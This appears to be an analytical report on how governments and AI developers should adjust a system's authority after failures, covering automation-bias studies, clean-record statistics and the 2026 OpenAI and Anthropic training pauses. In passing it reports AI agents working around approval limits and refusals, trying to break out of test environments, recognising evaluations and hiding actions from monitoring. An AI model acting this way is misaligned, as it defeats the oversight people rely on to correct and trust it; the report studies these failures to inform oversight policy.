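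Two American studies used a simpler task. In one, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and in most rounds could change their answer. With AI advice, the chance of changing it was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners are averse to AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot come closest to relying on it the right amount.

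The evidence for the shape of that curve is stronger than the evidence for its labels. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong, so changing an answer could be an improvement or a mistake. There were also few real experts at the far end of the curve. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. In the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as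 practice scores and knowledge of AI.

The cadets also took account of how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they were told it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when they were told testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. An official who responded this way to a supplier's test results would be doing well. But the study can't show that military training was the reason. Fewer than half of the cadets contacted took part, they did so three years after the public, and they were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%.

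The same study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but the counts suggest that not all of this was aversion. The 236 cadets played five easy rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and about four in nine of those, or 524, should have involved AI advice. The percentages are shares of 516 trials, so they seem to cover nearly every trial with AI advice, including those in which the cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. Keeping a correct answer isn't aversion, so the 45% is a poor measure of how often people wrongly ignore an AI.

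Results from other simulations conflict on whether people more often trust machines too much or too little. In two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, random advice from a robot made people about 20% less accurate at identifying threats. The Australian Army Research Centre watched people make choices about lethal force in realistic simulations, and suggests that they may sometimes give an AI tool's data no weight.

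These results can all be right because the conditions differ. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research and concludes that the type of task and the level of automation indicate which error will dominate. Time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. A benefits clerk under time pressure may therefore follow the same software that her minister, who has to answer to parliament, wants to ban.

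The most relevant study of civil servants, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), reports three experiments in the Netherlands that compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. Participants in all three deferred to the algorithm no more than to the expert. In the second experiment, 904 people followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, run with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, did not show this pattern.

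Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination. That would be a good lesson, because people would watch for a particular fault without refusing all advice from algorithms. But nobody had tested these civil servants before the scandal, so they may never have followed advice selectively.

### Child-welfare screeners who overrode wrong scores

Officials can also distrust a tool more in the cases where it is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. To help them, a computer tool uses government records to score each case from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made it display wrong scores for some cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a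 supervisor's approval.

The staff's decisions had changed when the county introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it. Like Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted a missile warning in 1983, they had information from outside the system. They knew what the caller had alleged, which the score left out, and they could look at the family's records themselves.

A score is "wrong" here if it differs from what the tool would have shown without the fault, so the study doesn't establish how often staff were right about the child. Staff also followed some of the wrong scores. Still, if the county had scrapped the tool because of the fault, staff would have lost the correct scores too, and if it had required them to follow the tool, they would have acted on more of the wrong ones.

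### Human oversight as the usual remedy

After a failure, governments often keep the machine and require a person to check its decisions. This looks like a moderate response, and it may reassure the public. Longoni and colleagues found that an algorithm's failure did not lower trust in other algorithms when a person made the final decision.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that, besides doing too little good, the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms seem acceptable and letting agencies and suppliers pass the blame to front-line staff. He proposes that an agency first show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would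 then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

The hotline staff in Allegheny County are a partial counterexample, since they did catch errors. But Green's demand for evidence fits their case well, because an agency with a similar tool could find out whether its staff have the information to spot a wrong score, and whether they use it, before relying on them to do so.

A check can even add errors. If clerks review all 100,000 decisions made by the agency's software, catch half of its 4,000 errors and wrongly overturn 1% of the correct decisions, the number of errors falls to 2,960. If they wrongly overturn 3%, it rises to 4,880, which is worse than the software alone. At ten minutes a case, the agency would be paying about ten full-time clerks either way.

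More accurate software can lead people to check its decisions less carefully. Someone who has approved 500 correct decisions in a row probably won't read the next one very closely. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review of automation research that found people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

Another objection is cost, which made Rudolf Rojas of the US Agriculture Department doubt that agencies could keep a person involved at every step. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he would let agents work without one only if they had minimal access rights and the agency had a good risk-management framework, an analysis of its networks, a buffer zone between those networks and outside systems, and continuous monitoring.

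These conditions may well do more good than a tired clerk, particularly against hidden instructions she couldn't see. But a shortage of money doesn't show that human checks are unnecessary. If a task needs a person's judgement and the department can't afford one, it may not be able to afford the agent either. Rojas's approach is strongest for tasks where access limits prevent serious damage, and weakest for decisions such as refusing a benefit, where the agent can do harm while staying within its permissions.

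### Do governments learn too little?

Many critics of government technology would find it strange to worry about overcorrection, because they see officials repeating mistakes. For more than two years after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, the agency that pays student grants kept using an algorithm to help choose which students to investigate for fraud. It stopped in June 2023, after journalists reported that the accused students were disproportionately from migrant backgrounds. The education minister apologised in 2024, and the government agreed to compensate the students.

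The two agencies had different systems, but both chose people for fraud checks in ways that disadvantaged some groups. An official who had learned that lesson from the first scandal would have examined the student algorithm at once. Similarly, Australia began averaging people's income at about the time Michigan stopped making fully automatic fraud findings, many of which may have rested on the same error. The legal presumption in favour of computers has outlasted the Horizon judgment, and the US Army kept running Patriot largely automatically despite Hawley's warning.

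Both complaints can be true of the same government. It may suspend a system that made the news for longer than necessary while a similar fault continues in an office that has had no press coverage. Suspending one system is quick and visible, whereas searching every ministry for the same fault takes years and may produce more bad news.

Cases drawn from courts and inquiries also make undercorrection look more common than it is. If a government learns too little from a failure, the next victims may sue, but nobody holds an inquiry when it gives up a useful tool, because the extra errors look like ordinary mistakes by staff. Even the Air Force's order that Patriot crews ask permission before every shot, which could have been a disastrous overcorrection, led to no deaths that anyone could investigate.

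### Whether governments used less AI

The available American figures suggest that failures have not caused a general retreat from AI. In July 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, reported that 11 agencies had listed 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Their listed uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. This growth came after the scandals in Michigan and Australia were well known, though American agencies may not have thought either was relevant to a chatbot.

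The agent incidents of 2026 came later, and yearly counts are too coarse to show an immediate effect. The officials Will quoted in October, three months after the attack on Hugging Face, described more use of AI. The Library of Congress often got more proposals for AI experiments than it could support. A research office at the National Institutes of Health had moved within a year from using AI for personal productivity to building applications for particular purposes. The State Department had added AI to the training of new diplomats. The National Nuclear Security Administration was more selective, using only specific models and monitoring them continuously.

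Speakers at a government innovation conference are likely to be enthusiasts, so their accounts are weak evidence about agencies in general. Military use seems to have grown too. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite press reports that American forces relied extensively on an AI system to speed up targeting in the 2026 war against Iran.

A State Department official estimates that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week on average. If that were true of all its roughly 58,000 users, banning it would lose the department 116,000 hours a week, the work of 2,900 full-time employees. The real figure is probably much lower, because many registered users may hardly open the chatbot and the estimate comes from the department that runs it. But even a tenth of that would be a lot to lose as a precaution against a failure in some unrelated agent.

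Failures may have slowed agencies' adoption of AI even if total use rose. If an agency would have doubled its use without a scandal but instead increased it by half, the scandal held it back. A few offices may also have cut back while the total rose. To detect either effect, researchers would have to compare agencies that had reason to connect a failure with their own software against similar agencies that didn't, and count what each allowed its systems to do before and after the failure.

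## Matching permission to a system's record

An office is less likely to overreact to a failure, or to ignore one, if it decides beforehand what record a system needs to keep its authority. Setting that standard takes some arithmetic, because a record without failures can be surprisingly weak evidence of reliability.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the head of the licensing office tries her software on 300 forms and finds no mistakes. If the software got 1% of forms wrong, it would have a 4.9% chance of getting all 300 right (0.99³⁰⁰). If it got 0.5% wrong, the chance would be 22%. She can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.5%.

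More generally, after n independent cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is very nearly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Thirty clean cases leave room for a failure rate of 10%, and a supplier who claims fewer than one failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean cases to support it.

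One mistake during the test doesn't have to end it, but the office then needs more cases to support the same claim.

| Failures in the test | Cases needed for "below 1%" | Cases needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

The office should fix the size of the test and the number of permitted failures before testing starts. Software that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. If the supplier can run ten such tests, each with new cases, the chance of at least one clean result is about 40%. A supplier that presents one clean test should therefore have to say how many others it ran.

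The rarer a harm is, the longer the record needed to show that a system rarely causes it. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated the distance needed for driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

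By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Even if they had caused no deaths, the statistical upper bound on their death rate would be 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are far more common. Waymo reports about 80% fewer crashes with any injury, and about 90% fewer with a serious one, than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Those are the company's figures, but insurance claims show a similar reduction. In a study of 25.3 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, the cars led to two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

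A regulator can reasonably allow such cars on the road before it knows their death rate, as long as fewer injuries usually mean fewer deaths. That is probably true of cars, but an agency would need to check it for other systems, because software that makes fewer small mistakes in benefit payments may still make more ruinous ones.

### What one failure should change

After a failure, an office needs an estimate as well as an upper bound. Suppose it starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n cases with f failures, its estimate should be

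(f + 1)/(n + 2)

A single failure raises the estimated chance of failure from 0.1% to 0.2% after 999 successes, and from 9% to 17% after only nine.

If the office tolerates a failure rate of up to 1%, the failure shouldn't change either decision. The system with the long record is still well below the limit, while the one with the short record was already far above it and should never have had permission. Under this rule, a single failure changes the decision only if it comes after between 99 and 196 successes. An office that withdraws permission after a first failure may be right to do so, but often it granted permission too early.

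An estimated failure rate just below the 1% limit is a weak safeguard, though. After 99 successes the estimate is 0.99%, but there is still a 37% chance that the true rate is above 1%. If the office waits for 300 successes, that chance falls to about 5%. If the system then fails once, the estimate rises to only 0.66%, but the chance that the true rate is above 1% rises to 19%. The office then has good reason to reduce the system's authority until it has handled about 475 cases in total with no further failures, but much less reason to switch it off.

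The uniform prior is a poor starting point for most commercial software because it implies an expected failure rate of 50%. An office that expected a 1% failure rate, as firmly as if it had already seen 100 cases, would raise its estimate only to 1.8% after nine successes and a failure. The choice of prior matters a great deal with ten cases but hardly at all with a thousand. The 1% estimate also depends on the office having picked the right reference class.

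### When the arithmetic fails

These formulas assume that cases are independent, and many aren't. If the 300 test forms came from 30 accountants who each used one template, the software might get all the forms on a given template right or all of them wrong. The test would then amount to 30 cases, and the upper bound would be about 10% instead of 1%.

Cases are even harder to count when the system is an agent. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents in which it worked around the limits of an approval system. Each step could look acceptable on its own, even though nobody would have approved the result. Three hundred acceptable actions by an agent may therefore count as only one case.

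The conditions can also change. Nearly all of Waymo's early driverless miles were on ordinary streets, so they were weak evidence of how its cars would perform on motorways, where it began carrying the public in November 2025. An average can also hide a weakness. Waymo had a low crash rate over 127 million miles, but in the autumn of 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 occasions on which its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. The district recorded more after Waymo changed the software.

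A system's record can mislead officials about its next version, which may behave better or worse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that gave models a chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a hard problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and its successor Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that these results don't describe normal use. Astra's result is also hard to interpret without the number of tests, since zero attempts in 60 tests would be consistent with a true rate of 5%, and zero in 600 with a rate of 0.5%. About four weeks later, OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

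Success on ordinary cases, however many, puts no upper bound on a system's failure rate against an attacker, who chooses the cases on purpose. A test doesn't provide one either if the system can recognise it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Language models can sometimes recognise a test without being programmed to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one test and one real conversation, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

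A system can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. But if it does behave differently, the test results could mislead an office, which can reduce that risk by checking the system's ordinary work after the fact. These checks also give the best evidence of how the system behaves in the conditions the office cares about.

### Widening and withdrawing authority

An office can let a system's authority grow with its record. It can start with parallel running, in which the software decides every form but nobody acts on its answers. Clerks decide the same forms without seeing those answers, and a senior clerk settles any disagreement without knowing which answer came from the software. The senior clerk also has to check a sample of the forms on which both agree, since both may be wrong.

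The licensing office handles 50,000 forms a year, about 200 each working day, so it could collect 300 cases in two days. Those cases might all come from one busy week, or from one trade whose licences expire together, so a minimum period of several months is as useful as a minimum number of cases.

After that, the software can have limited authority over decisions that are easy to reverse. It might pass complete forms but leave all rejections to clerks. A wrong rejection could stop someone from working, so the office might tolerate errors in 1% of approvals but only 0.1% of rejections. Before letting the software reject forms, the office would need about 3,000 rejections from parallel running, all of them correct. If the software rejects one form in ten, collecting them would take 150 working days. If that is too slow, the office can accept a higher error rate or keep the clerks, but it should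 say openly which it has chosen.

The office also needs to decide how many errors should trigger withdrawal. Software with exactly the tolerated error rate of 1% makes ten errors in 1,000 cases on average. If the office withdraws it at 11 errors, it has about a 42% chance of stopping software that is performing as agreed. With a trigger of 16 errors, that chance falls to about 5%, and the office still has about an 84% chance of catching software whose error rate has doubled. The higher trigger is clearly better for small mistakes, but for something as harmful as a false accusation of fraud, the office might choose the lower one and accept more needless withdrawals.

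Some events should lead the office to withdraw permission, however few errors the system has made. An agent that gets around a refusal, as the Medicare agent did, has shown that its permissions don't reliably limit it. The office can't treat that as one error in 1,000, because every other limit on the agent also depends on the agent obeying it.

When an office withdraws permission, it can usually return the software to parallel running instead of switching it off. The software's mistakes then harm nobody, and it keeps producing evidence that could help it regain trust. Before the office restores the software's authority, the supplier should identify the cause of the failure, show that the repair handles the cases that went wrong, and pass a new test. If the repair changed much of the software, the count should restart from zero. The restriction should also expire on a set date unless someone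 gives reasons to renew it, because rules tend to stay in force after the people who remember their purpose have left.

A project manager whose software has made 15 errors has a strong reason not to find the sixteenth, and a supplier may steer easy cases into the test, so someone else should count the errors. No office can run the three million cases needed to show that a disaster happens less than once in a million. For harms that severe, the office has to restrict what the system can reach, whatever its record.

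### American rules on high-impact systems

American federal rules contain much of this procedure but few numbers. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply and must stop using any such system that doesn't meet these requirements.

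The memorandum also asks agencies to watch for changes in the system, its data and the way they use it, which is a good safeguard against relying on an old record. But it doesn't specify how many cases a test should include, what failure rate is acceptable or when an agency may give a system more authority. The budget office could hardly set one acceptable failure rate for both medical devices and licence applications, but it could require each agency to publish its own.

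A small, time-limited pilot is also exempt from the requirements if the agency's chief AI officer approves it and the agency tracks it. The same officer can waive individual requirements for a particular system. The pilot exemption makes sense because an agency needs a way to build a record of how a system performs. But if the pilot makes real decisions about people, its mistakes can harm them before anyone has tested the system. The rules do not apply to national security systems.

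Two other memoranda deal mainly with purchasing. M-25-22, issued the same day as M-25-21, covers AI contracts in general, and M-26-04, issued in December 2025, directs agencies to require that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral. Neither makes a system's authority depend on its failure rate.

### Duties to report incidents

An office can't respond to a failure elsewhere if nobody reports it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. But the EU has postponed most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so these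 deadlines will probably have little effect on government software before then. A separate reporting duty already applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach at least 29 days after recording it, so a 15-day limit would have roughly halved the delay.

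However, the California law probably wouldn't have covered the breach. Most of its definition concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that reads aggregate health statistics falls far short of that, though other officials could learn a lot from the case.

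Neither law lets officials calculate a failure rate, because developers have to report incidents but not how often their systems worked. By contrast, California requires companies testing driverless cars to report each collision within ten days and their mileage annually, so anyone can calculate a collision rate.

### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over would have been reasonable.

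Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, but still let it test with a person at the wheel. Waymo, which was running driverless cars in the same city, kept its permits, and the following March the state let it expand its paid service to Los Angeles. The department had used a smaller penalty in August 2023, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine.

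The department said it had suspended Cruise mainly because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. It said Cruise had at first shown it the video only up to the initial stop. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later reported that staff had tried to play all of it, that connection problems may have prevented officials from seeing the end, and that nobody from the company had pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

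The evidence on safety alone was thinner. When Cruise recalled 950 cars, it estimated that a similar crash might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had an interest in estimating a low rate, and one crash can't confirm or refute the estimate. But permits depend on the operator's reports, and a regulator that doubts those reports has lost its main source of evidence. Doubts about Cruise's reports affected the evidence from every mile it had driven, but not Waymo's record.

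Suspending one company and not the other was therefore well supported. The main weakness was that the department gave Cruise a list of steps for getting its permits back but no end date and no published numerical test, so the public couldn't tell how close the company was to returning. Cruise never resumed driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding the project in December 2024.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

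Amsterdam withdrew Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for closer investigation, before it had caused a scandal. The city had tried hard to make the model fair after the childcare benefits affair. It left out nationality and gender, consulted experts and welfare recipients, and tested the model on old cases, according to *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

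Those tests showed that the model wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. The developers reweighted the training data, which reduced the difference. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 new applications, alongside its caseworkers. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November, after spending about half a million euros.

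Some of the new bias may have been due to chance, because the 1,600 applications were divided into smaller groups. Amsterdam didn't have to settle that, because the model had also failed to outperform the people it was meant to help. A city that wants to replace its current method should have to show that the new one is better, and the pilot had shown no improvement.

Of the three decisions, this one was the most evidence-based. It concerned one model and one task, and was based on a comparison with the real alternative on new cases. The result doesn't show that every fraud model will fail, or that Amsterdam's caseworkers are fair, which the city would need to test in the same way.

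### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 two developers restricted their own work. Their pauses differed in what prompted them and in what would end them.

| Developer and date | What stopped | Reason given | Grounds for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training of models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face and the abilities of Astra | New safety and security requirements in place |
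| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models, for 11 days | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Escape tests, repairs and better monitoring |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks | A wish for higher standards, with no incident | The company's satisfaction with its progress by January |

OpenAI had set some of its thresholds in advance. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "High" level of capability, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, which also requires them during development. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra's cyber abilities had reached the Critical level. The company acted without waiting for certainty that the model was dangerous, which puts the burden of proof in a sensible place.

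Astra had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so holding it back partly because of other models' behaviour was a kind of spillover. It was justified because the attack had exposed weaknesses in the research environments where OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a fairly specific response. Right after the attack, the company stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided one by one which could safely resume. Smaller-scale training continued while the largest run was on hold.

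The same announcement contains an unusually precise condition for withdrawing permission. If OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the models it watches use, but the pause rule depends on it.

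The conditions for restarting the large run were much vaguer. OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended, and it restarted the run once it had put its new requirements in place. It gave no failure rate or number of tests, so although outsiders can see which protections it added, they can't tell what result would have kept the run on hold.

The evidence was better in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found several ways out through previously unknown flaws, and the company made repairs before resuming on 1 October. Eleven days without an escape would have shown very little, because the two escapes that led to OpenAI's pauses were about ten weeks apart. At that rate, an 11-day stretch has about an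 85% chance of passing without an escape even if nobody has fixed anything. Deliberate attempts to escape can reveal far more in the same time.

But OpenAI was judging its own repairs. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this by late October. By the 3/n rule, which is only a rough guide, OpenAI would need about 30 weeks without another such escape to show from its record alone, with 95% confidence, that they now happen less than once in ten weeks. That would take it to late April 2027. Any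 new version of the models or the safeguards would weaken that evidence.

Anthropic, by contrast, had committed to pausing training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In August it said it did not have to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). A month later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up.

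On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. He said the delay was not a response to any incident, and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. It introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successor, well short of the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, as UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) points out.

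A pause before anything goes wrong can do more good than one afterwards, and Anthropic used the time partly to repair more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. But this pause has the least specific conditions of the three. Anthropic says it wants better security and alignment, meaning models that behave as people intend, but nobody outside the company can check in January whether it got them. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished the initial training of other models and would have spent the period on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would expose such a trick. A published test would make the question much easier to answer.

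In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. Whether or not he is right about the years, six weeks is too short to build a record showing that a rare disaster is unlikely, though it can be long enough to fix known faults.

Both companies currently decide for themselves when they have done enough. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's next model still depends on the company's own judgement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes laws that would require testing, audits and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. WPXI reports that he would also block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. That would come close to the licensing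 office's procedure if legislators wrote down the thresholds and had someone other than the developer do the counting.
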